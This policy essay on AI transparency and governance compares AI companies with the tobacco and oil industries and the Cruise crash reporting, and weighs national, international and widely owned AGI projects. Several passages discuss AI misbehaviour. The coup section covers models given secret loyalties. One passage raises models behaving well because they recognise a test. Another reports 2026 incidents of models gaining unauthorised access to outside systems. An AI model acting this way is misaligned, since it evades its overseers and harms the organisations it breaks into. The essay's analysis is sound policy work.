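By the early 1950s outside researchers had good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. Tobacco companies paid for research that confirmed the danger, but also paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain it was. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". When the government first required a warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, the companies lobbied to keep it to a single line and fought a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. What they had known came out largely through lawsuits. In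 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

The oil companies' knowledge was more like a forecast. In 1968 scientists at the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming, and between 63 and 83 per cent of their projections proved accurate. The company publicly called such projections speculative. An engineer warned the trade body's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt", and six months later, in 1980, the trade body published a booklet that played down the risk.

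Bommasani and colleagues did not claim that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. Tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of AI companies often say that theirs might be, and have voluntarily published safety frameworks and test results. Tobacco companies also knew about deaths that had already happened, while an AI company mostly has test results and predictions, which its own staff may interpret in different ways. An AI company that withholds an uncertain forecast is therefore not necessarily covering up a known harm.

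Like tobacco and fossil fuel companies, AI companies know more than their regulators about the products they earn money from. AI is harder to oversee in one respect, because outsiders cannot study an internal model unless its owner allows it. Doctors could study smokers without the tobacco companies' permission, and climate scientists could measure the atmosphere. Their results were public long before the companies' files were. An AI company would not need to manufacture doubt, because it could just say nothing.

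The tobacco case also shows that publication alone may not be enough. The link between smoking and cancer was public for more than a decade before the first warning appeared on a packet, and tobacco companies used that time to confuse people about it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want independent experts to check AI companies' claims as well as read them.

### The Cruise crash

The best-documented recent case of a company leaving a regulator with an incomplete account of what its AI did followed a driverless-car crash in San Francisco. Cruise, which General Motors owned, ran a driverless taxi service in the city. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour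 before stopping again.

Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and General Motors had hired. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. They found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging by the next morning, before the company briefed any officials. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the company for the original collision. Staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself".

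| Who | What Cruise told them on 3 October | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | A spoken summary and a written report, both without the dragging; the video call failed at the crucial part, but Cruise sent the full video that afternoon | First written account of the dragging on 3 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | No mention of the dragging; the DMV recalls a video that ended when the car first stopped | Heard of the second movement from another agency; full video on 13 October |
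| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services | By telephone, that the car had stopped on impact | Full video on 19 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials | The full video, which played properly and which they discussed with Cruise | |

Some of this is disputed. Cruise's employees said they had tried to show the DMV the full video and that a poor internet connection might have interfered. The law firm Quinn Emanuel could not determine which version they had played, but it concluded that nobody had pointed out the dragging aloud.

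Officials also lacked information they needed to assess the danger. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers worked out that the car could have kept going for as much as 100 feet. It stopped sooner only because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software misclassified the difference in wheel speeds as a faulty sensor. Engineering and safety staff asked that day whether to take the cars off the road, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. Regulators had no part in that decision because they didn't know there was a decision to make.

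Reporting rules made the omission an offence. A standing order NHTSA issued in 2021 required Cruise to report the crash within a day and update the report on the tenth day. The form required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) records that both reports left out the dragging. A paralegal filed the second report, and nobody had told them to add the dragging. If Cruise had only had to talk to the agency, it could have argued that sending the video was enough.

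The permits gave several agencies a reason to ask questions and compare the answers. On 11 October, the DMV told the Commission's staff that it was trying to get a longer video. Forbes had by then reported the dragging, citing a local politician. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The California DMV (2023) said it stopped the company's testing partly because the omission had kept officials from evaluating the cars promptly. In suspending the permit to carry passengers, it added that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

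On the day of the suspension, Cruise said in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called this misleading because Cruise had kept the full account from the commission for 15 days. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise paid the maximum penalty of $7,500 for each of those days, or $112,500 in total. NHTSA fined Cruise another $1.5 million.

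In January 2024, an investigation that Cruise commissioned from Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that involved intent. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes an agreement under which Cruise would pay $500,000 and prosecutors would hold off for three years if it met their conditions. Companies sometimes accept such agreements to avoid a trial, so the admission does not settle what individual employees intended. Still, a company's investigation of itself can reach a milder conclusion than prosecutors do, even with unlimited access to the documents.

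The fines totaled about $2.1 million, or about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise took its cars off the streets across the country, and General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees. The DMV could take away the permits because Cruise needed its permission to operate. An AI company generally needs no permit to use a model internally, so an official who discovered a similar omission would have much less to threaten it with.

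The crash was also unusually hard to hide. It happened on a public street, firefighters freed the woman from under the car, and cameras recorded everything. The company still took a month to describe the dragging in writing to the federal regulator.

### Federal crash reporting since Cruise

NHTSA has kept its crash-reporting order but loosened it. An amended version took effect in June 2025. It gives companies five days to file the first report instead of one, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some kinds of report and did little about companies that underreport crashes.

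The order is temporary. Mondaq explained in 2025 that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule because the order was due to expire in April 2026. In May 2026 NHTSA was instead applying to reinstate its approval to collect the reports for three years, with changes. The following month it withdrew a separate proposal for a voluntary programme in which makers of driverless cars would have given it more safety information, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

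The regulator can read far more of these crash reports than the public can. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that were standing still in moving traffic with driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted why they had stopped from the public version. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more deaths, with the same kind of information redacted. A crash that happens with driver assistance on was not necessarily caused by it, and readers would need the missing descriptions to judge whether it was.

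In May 2026, descriptions of crashes involving Tesla's driverless taxis became public, making it clearer what such redactions can hide. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator had been driving in at least two of the crashes. One drove a car over a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a barricade at about 9 miles an hour. Neither crash was serious, but the public had been unable to tell whether Tesla's software or its staff was driving. NHTSA already had that information and could assess the cars, but outsiders could not assess how well NHTSA was doing its job.

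### Hidden capabilities and political power

Oversight also exists to stop people from using a powerful technology to put themselves beyond anyone's control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a country. Stix and colleagues raise a similar possibility in their study of hidden models.

Davidson and his co-authors start from the observation that nobody has been able to take or hold power alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, the dictator would need far fewer willing people. They identify three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone who builds a model could give it a secret loyalty, which it might keep after the government or the army had adopted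 it. Or a few people could have sole access to unmatched abilities, such as hacking or military planning.

Secrecy contributes differently to each of these. A secret loyalty survives only if nobody competent looks for it. Sole access to a capability is most useful when courts, legislatures and rival companies haven't heard of it and so cannot object. An obedient AI workforce could be dangerous even if everyone knew about it. The plotters in these scenarios could be company executives, but they could equally be a head of state or senior officials who control a government's AI systems.

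Critics can fairly call this scenario speculative, because it assumes AI that can replace most of a state's workers, and probably robots or weapons that can hold territory. No company has shown anything like that, and even a company with a very capable model still needs electricity, chips and buildings that the police can reach. Several leading companies also have similar capabilities, so any one of them would struggle to gain abilities that nobody else had. That protection would weaken if automated AI research let one company secretly pull ahead of the others.

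Employees might also expose a plot, since some were already worried enough in November 2026 to speak to Mills, a journalist. But relying on them would be a mistake. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and two written reports still omitted it.

Publishing the weights of a model that could help with a coup would give other plotters the same help. Telling only the president about the model would do harm if the president were the one planning to misuse it. The argument therefore supports sharing information about the strongest models' capabilities with several bodies that can check one another, such as a legislature, a regulator and outside auditors. It is a much weaker argument for publishing the models themselves.

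### Whether secrecy corrupts decisions over time

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a more general case in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay about Cold War military technology. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions" and argued that a country gains more from it in the long run than from secrecy, even against an enemy.

Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy stops an enemy from copying a weapon or preparing a defence. But secrecy also cuts a project off from outside experts who could point out its mistakes. When people inside the project disagree, they cannot appeal to those experts, so whoever has more influence tends to win. Managers avoid changes of course that would embarrass them. Since nobody outside can see how they make decisions, they also have less reason to avoid waste, delay and favouritism. People carry these habits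 into the next secret project, and the organisation gets worse.

In Kantrowitz's account, secrecy works well for a short time. Scientists who join a secret project from an open field bring that field's habits of argument with them, and an emergency discourages them from serving their own interests. He could therefore explain the Manhattan Project's success as an exception.

Published criticism of the essay focuses on its lack of evidence, since Kantrowitz gave few examples and cited few sources. Private companies routinely develop products in secret and keep functioning. Some secret government bodies have also done well for decades. The National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of breaking ciphers, years before academics published it. The disagreement depends mainly on whether the harm from secrecy grows over time. If it stays about the same,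 a country can weigh it against the benefits and may reasonably keep its secrets. Nobody has measured whether the harm grows, and doing so would be difficult because a secret organisation can also hide its failures.

A company that makes a bad product in secret finds out when customers refuse to buy it. That comparison is less reassuring for AI, because customers cannot correct a mistake in how a company supervises an internal model if they never encounter the result. If Kantrowitz was right, the careful habits of today's AI researchers are also poor evidence of how their companies will behave after ten years of secrecy, because many of these researchers began their careers when laboratories still published their methods.

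### Whether officials could use more information

A practical objection is that officials might not know what to do with more information. AI companies pay far more than governments, the subject changes every few months, and a regulator who receives thousands of pages may miss the one that matters. A company could even hide a problem in a long disclosure.

Cruise's dealings with its regulators show this on a small scale. The company assumed that officials would watch a video with nine camera views, notice the dragging and ask about it. San Francisco's officials did ask once they had seen the whole recording clearly, and they needed no training in AI to do so. Companies should therefore have to explain in writing what happened, and face a penalty for leaving out something important, so that officials don't have to discover problems the company already knows about.

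Officials can also ask for information in a form they can use. After the crash, NHTSA required Cruise to report every 90 days on how far its cars had driven, changes to their software and the traffic laws they had broken. Cruise also had to name the safety measurements that would lead it to expand or cut back its service. An official doesn't need to know how to build a driverless car to see that a company has passed a limit it set for itself.

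AI models will often be harder to judge than cars. A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, and it takes a specialist to tell. Governments can hire specialists, as Britain has for its AI Security Institute, or bring in outsiders bound to confidentiality. Someone replying to Transformer's article doubted that this would be simple, asking how companies could share test results without leaking them to rivals or hostile states, and whether compulsory disclosure would drive models underground. Both concerns are reasons to design the rules carefully. But secrecy also helps keep officials inexpert, because a government that receives no information about internal models has little use for people who could interpret it.

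Even well-informed governments can be slow. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, after years of fact-finding and opposition from carmakers. At that pace, learning about a new AI model a few months late would matter little, but the delay matters more when a rival can reach a similar ability within months, as happened with Mythos.

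## Whether a government or international project would be safer

A government that struggles to oversee private companies could build advanced AI itself, or share the work with other governments. This would remove the companies' profit motive, and intelligence agencies know more than companies about keeping out foreign spies. But a government also commands police and soldiers, and can make it a crime to reveal what it is doing.

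Most proposals fit one of four arrangements. Several companies could keep competing under stricter regulation. One country, most likely the United States, could merge its private projects into a national one. A group of countries could run a joint laboratory modeled on CERN. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes the fourth, in which companies sell shares to investors worldwide and work under government rules, with legal protection against seizure.

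Today's companies compete under light regulation, and nobody has tried the alternatives with frontier AI, so the entries in this table are judgements.

| | Several regulated companies | One national project | International laboratory | Widely held companies under public rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race dynamics** | Companies race unless rules restrain them | Ends the race at home but may intensify the one abroad | Ends the race only if members close their own projects | Companies still race, but foreign investors have less reason to compete |
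| **Security against theft** | A thief needs only the weakest company | Strongest defences, most tempting target | Hard, with staff from many countries | Much like several companies, with some data centres abroad |
| **Safety effort** | Depends on regulators and customers | One set of limits, which leaders could also drop | Could pool expertise, but may work slowly | Depends on regulators and shareholders |
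| **Concentration of power** | Lowest if no company pulls far ahead | Highest | Governments share control of one powerful laboratory | Company and state can each block the other, but votes follow wealth |
| **Accountability** | Courts, regulators and customers | Legislators and inspectors, if they know enough | Member governments | Courts, regulators and shareholders |
| **Visibility** | Low without disclosure rules | Probably lowest | High at CERN, but AI needs more secrecy | Some financial disclosure |

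### What the Manhattan Project kept secret

The Manhattan Project was publicly owned, but Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and that even they learned very little. Officials briefed Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, and two other House leaders in February 1944, and four senators that June. The rest of Congress voted to fund the project without knowing its purpose.

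Harry Truman came close to finding out about the atomic bomb project in 1943, when he led a Senate committee that investigated waste in war spending. The Secretary of War asked him to leave the project alone, and he agreed. Truman still knew almost nothing about the bomb when he became vice president in January 1945. He learned what it was after President Roosevelt died in April, less than four months before he used it.

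Soviet intelligence knew about the atomic bomb long before Truman did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was nearly a copy of it. Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, which became the United States' most important rival after the war, though it was more effective against Germany and Japan, its wartime enemies.

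The project's scientists also had to judge a danger to everyone on Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. Further calculations gave the same result, and the project went ahead with its test in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, more than a year after the test. They concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself, but recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

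The physicists were right, and they had the expertise to settle the question, but nobody outside the project could check their work or object to the test. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the project as accepting a small risk of igniting the atmosphere, and notes that several of the project's scientists later blamed its lack of caution on mistaken beliefs about how close rivals were. Four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but the committee did not have to follow their advice. A publicly owned AI project under similar secrecy would be even less visible than a company is now.

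### One western project or several

Many proposals for a national project assume that it would be safer than competing companies. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, questioned this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They compared how having one project or several would affect racing, security and power.

Competing companies have a reason to neglect safety to get ahead of one another. A single project would remove much of that pressure, but its advantage may be smaller than it seems, because teams within the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Customers may also prefer a safer product, if they can tell which one is safer.

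A government project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might build a longer lead, which could give it time to slow down at the dangerous stage between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by pooling its own, possibly faster. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could hold back the American project, and China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had set up the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause, however long its lead.

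A single project would have fewer systems for a spy to break into and could use the government's best defences. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would have more people and buildings to protect. Forethought thought the weights would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to get them. Centralising might therefore do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

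The researchers worried most about concentration of power. A single project would have no competitors, so fewer people would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work closely with the government, which would remove another independent centre of power. This would make it easier for a small group to stage a coup, or to give the AI a secret loyalty without anyone finding out. A well-designed project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and could limit its own right to lobby or to buy media companies. But these safeguards would depend on policy, which leaders can reverse more easily than they can ignore competitors.

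Forethought concluded that nobody should be confident either way, and that centralising was "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. The researchers gave several conditions that could reverse this verdict:

- Only a single project can protect its weights well enough.
- Regulation fails to restrain racing between American companies.
- China speeds up less than the United States does.
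- Somebody designs a single project that reliably shares its AI and guards against a coup.
- The dangers of AI takeover, or of weapons spreading, outweigh those of concentrated power.
- A good version of a single project is politically achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects are bad.
- Centralisation will happen whatever anyone does.

The researchers doubted that centralisation was inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. A company that automated its research might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. To prevent this, a government could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Governments can also get involved through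 contracts and partnerships without merging the companies.

The analysis gives too little weight to a simple argument for having fewer projects. If each of n projects has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of five projects fails is about 23 per cent. The same formula applies to theft, since a thief needs to succeed only once. A single project would be safer in this respect as long as its own risk stayed below 23 per cent, even if it were considerably more careless than each of the five. In practice, companies that use similar methods are likely to fail in similar ways, so the true figure for five would be lower. Anyone who expects AI takeover to be likely should take this argument more seriously than Forethought's researchers did, who put the chance of disaster from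 misaligned AI below 10 per cent.

They thought the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects. One of their suggestions combines the two arrangements. A central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, and private companies would develop and sell the products.

### How to make a national project safer

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but asks what would make a centralised project less dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions four priorities but describes only three: the project should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI systems with human intentions, keep the option of abandoning a fast race, and plan from the start for what happens after it builds AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse also lists seven safety features that would support these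 priorities.

| Feature | How it would work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report at regular intervals, after set increases in computation, and when a listed ability appears; they can also dissent anonymously | The US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but longer pauses need senior approval | The cord that Toyota workers pull to stop a production line |
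| Board oversight | Technical experts can block new training runs and internal uses | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests the safety methods and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Inspectors general in federal agencies |
| Geopolitics division | Separate staff track rivals and plan for crises, such as weight theft or a coup by insiders | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
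| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping to an AI treaty | A joint US–Soviet experiment in monitoring nuclear tests |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may decide and how far they may speed up the work | |

The project's safety would depend mostly on its pause rules. Technical teams would have to give the board a safety case before training began, after the first stage of training, before internal deployment, and whenever they wanted to give the model more access. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. These reviews would catch internal dangers that a check at release misses. A private company that stops at such a checkpoint may fall behind a less careful rival, but a single national project could apply the same limits to all frontier work in its country.

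Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Following these rules would therefore delay AGI, which is a serious political problem because a government would probably create the project to get AGI before China does. The limit on automated research would also cause delay. If AI made the research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

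The geopolitics division would be separate from the teams building AGI, which might otherwise exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. This separation is a direct lesson from the Manhattan Project. Compared with this separation, the right to halt a training run depends more on the people who hold it. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff could have advised stopping a hacking test, but advised that this was unnecessary.

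These features address accidents better than abuses of power. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves most questions about concentrated power outside the paper's scope, though the paper does include preparing for a possible coup. The board would get its authority from Congress, but Forethought's researchers asked what would stop a sufficiently powerful project from ignoring such checks, and none of the seven features resolves this problem. Most of the features would also work in private companies if Congress required them, so they are only a weak argument for public ownership.

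### An international laboratory

An international AI laboratory would avoid giving one country sole control. CERN has shown that many governments can run an expensive scientific project together for decades and publish the results. Such a laboratory might seem fairer than an American project, and rival powers might accept it more readily.

CERN can be open because particle physics gives criminals and hostile states little they can use. Bostrom doubts that an AI laboratory could prevent espionage if its staff came from all over the world and some had diplomatic protection. He also expects an international AI project to be slow to set up and to need a lot of public money. The project would end the race only if its members agreed to close or ban their own projects, and he thinks there is currently little political will for that.

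Intelsat offers a more commercial model. Governments created it to build a worldwide satellite network, and each member's vote depended mainly on how much it invested in the system and used it. The United States dominated at first, then gave other countries more influence. This model made cooperation attractive to members who expected a return on their money, but the Soviet Union and its allies still built a rival network, Intersputnik.

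European countries have agreed to set up a smaller joint project, the European Future AI Lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a public-private venture with more than €1 billion in initial funding that should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. The lab is meant to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI, so it would add a competitor to the race. It is also small by current standards. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic alone has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years.

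### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's proposal keeps AI in private companies but tries to give people everywhere a stake in them. It could involve one company or several. In the single-company example, investors around the world, including governments that might otherwise be rivals, buy shares in an American corporation. No foreign country could hold more than, say, 20 per cent. Some shares might carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, and the company could reserve the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. The US government would still set safety standards, and could block a dangerous product or stop development.

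Investors would need to trust that the government would not seize the company once it became very valuable. Bostrom suggests public pledges, laws and treaties against nationalisation, and placing some data centres abroad. A more unusual idea is to give several countries cryptographic keys and have the data centres shut down unless enough of those countries regularly send a signed message. No single country could then stop the company, but a large enough group of them could.

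Bostrom thinks this model has practical advantages over the Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat models. Corporate law and property rights already exist and have long been tested, whereas a treaty organisation would take years to build. Private investors could provide the money. Companies' leaders and shareholders would resist this model less than nationalisation. Because the company and the government could each block a project, neither would have complete control. Unlike Intelsat, the company would also have private investors, and the influential ones would have a reason to defend it against seizure.

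Bostrom also argues that it would share the benefits more widely than an American national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to almost 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, held equal shares in the national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the figure for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

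This difference is modest and concerns money more than control. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little say under Open Global Investment. Three American asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies. Sharing profits more equally would make AI safer only if it persuaded rival powers to race less. Bostrom also concedes that the share of profits and votes his model offers would not, at present, make those powers give up their own projects, though it might make the projects smaller or less urgent.

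*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) reports the criticism that investors have no reason to believe a government's promise not to seize a company that becomes vital to national security. Bostrom replies that this makes the open global investment model less likely to be adopted but no less desirable, and that demand for American bonds shows investors still expect the country to keep its commitments. Other critics say the model does too little about misuse or AI that escapes control. Bostrom answers that governments can add rules for these dangers, though he accepts that people who want to stop AGI altogether need a different plan.

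The writer Wei Dai objected on moral grounds that the model would reward founders and early investors for work that increased the danger to everyone. In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom answered that society does not usually confiscate money people made under the existing rules. Governments could still tax it more heavily, for example by adding ten percentage points to the tax on incomes or capital gains above a trillion dollars.

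The proposal also contains a conflict that has received less attention, because devices that protect a company from seizure, such as foreign data centres and shutdown keys, could also make the company harder for its own government to regulate. Wide ownership would not guarantee visibility either, since a company that avoided disclosure rules could have millions of owners who knew very little about its models. Bostrom lists disclosure rules among the reasons AI companies had avoided selling shares to the public, and suggests that regulators could waive some of these rules or that a company could list in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands.

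Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he did not hold it with great conviction. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 moved the real world slightly closer to the model, but without the treaties, the protection for foreign investors or strong federal safety rules. So far, people have mainly used the model as a realistic alternative to compare with nationalisation.

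### The best arguments for and against private companies

An important advantage of private companies over a state project is that someone else can regulate them. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can set binding safety rules for commercial reactors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the government's own weapons plants, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Department of Energy only has to respond to the board's recommendations, not accept them. A government that owned the leading AI project would have a similar reason to regulate itself leniently.

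A company is easier to sue than the US government, which has legal immunity except where it agrees to be sued. A company has no army, and it has to persuade customers, staff and officials to cooperate with it. When the White House asked Anthropic in 2026 not to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview, two separate bodies had to agree on what happened to a dangerous model. Independent companies can also expose one another's failures. Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's models before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Such an incident might have been much easier to keep quiet within a single classified project.

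Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) notes that major communications technologies have repeatedly prompted calls for central control in the name of safety or sharing the wealth, and it places current demands for public ownership of AI in that history. The history is a reason for caution about such demands, but it does not settle whether AI should be publicly owned, because AI's own makers warn that it could cause a catastrophe.

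One argument against private development is that companies depend on revenue. Anthropic cannot cancel about 80 per cent of its reported computing commitments, so it has to keep earning money even if its safety researchers want it to pause. Competition adds to the pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. Both companies did delay some work in 2026, which shows that they do not always put profit first, but they chose how long to wait and could have decided not to wait at all.

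Private companies also lack a general duty to put the public first. American law lets directors consider more than immediate profit, and a public benefit corporation has a wider legal mission, but neither gives the public control of the company. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary, non-binding commitment at the White House on their responsibilities.

Liability is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Common Dreams argues that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and that no company could compensate anyone for an existential catastrophe. The article so calls for licensing, independent tests and the power to stop dangerous work in advance. This is a strong argument against leaving companies alone, but it supports regulation at least as well as it supports public ownership.

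Three leading developers lost control of models within a short period in 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got into four public services besides Hugging Face. Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests run in other companies' environments, and a Meta model hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. The known causes included weak containment and careless testing, and a government laboratory could make those mistakes too.

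### Proposals for public ownership in 2026

By late 2026, American politicians of very different views wanted the public to own part of the AI industry. In June, President Trump spoke of the government taking stakes in AI companies and said it might pass those stakes on to the public. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI then offered the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the time. Masnick saw the offer as a payment to avoid political attacks and asked who would bear the loss if AI shares fell.

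*'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* (Hale, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a much larger stake, which would give the American public half of the AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. A one-time tax on the largest companies' stock would pay for it. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objected that the government would then have a reason to make sure the companies never failed. The same conflict of interest could affect safety, since delaying a dangerous model would also reduce the public's income.

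A 5 per cent government stake would give the public some of the profits but little power over what a company builds. Owning half the shares might give the government control, depending on the voting rights, but it would still need people who could judge whether a model was safe. Neither plan would automatically let outsiders see an unreleased model.

Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not own a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion, because people who fear what a few executives could do with such a technology have at least as much reason to fear a president who controls it.

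In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would leave the companies in private hands but give the federal government far more power over them. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and the department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, including before release. Companies that broke the rules could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that several employees of AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

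## What companies disclose voluntarily

Congress has not passed the Sanders and Casar bill or any of the milder bills. Much of what the public knows about frontier models still comes from documents that companies began publishing by choice. Some laws now require parts of these documents, but the companies write the documents and largely decide how detailed they are.

### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

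A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Google's framework, for example, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In spring 2025 Google warned that Gemini could reach the level for cyberattacks within a few months, as Transformer reported. Each company chooses its own levels and tests, and can revise them, as OpenAI began to do in August 2026.

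A system card, which Google calls a model card, records how one model did in those tests. Staff run the tests, sometimes with outside help, and the company usually publishes the card on the day it releases the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, system cards commonly also cover a model's uses, its safeguards, and the company's internal rules. Developers routinely include scores on public tests such as SWE-Bench Pro, which measures programming skill.

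Readers cannot always tell from a published score how dangerous a model is. OpenAI published the results of biological-weapons tests for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. An independent analyst quoted by Transformer could not tell from the multiple-choice tests whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. An uplift study, which compares how far people get on a dangerous task with and without the model's help, would provide better evidence, but these studies are expensive.

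A risk report covers a danger rather than a single product, so a company can write one about models it has not released. Anthropic's sabotage report examined whether its models might undermine the company's own work. Anthropic showed evaluators at METR existing internal documents and answered their questions.

The company decides what to leave out of each of these documents. Some omissions protect the public, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could guide an attacker, but others protect the company, and readers can't tell which from the gap alone. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told Transformer that the companies are evaluating their own work.

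### Three disputed promises

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would report on significant new public models more powerful than the industry frontier. The commitment gave GPT-4 as an example of the frontier at that time, and set no deadline for reporting or penalty for failing to report.

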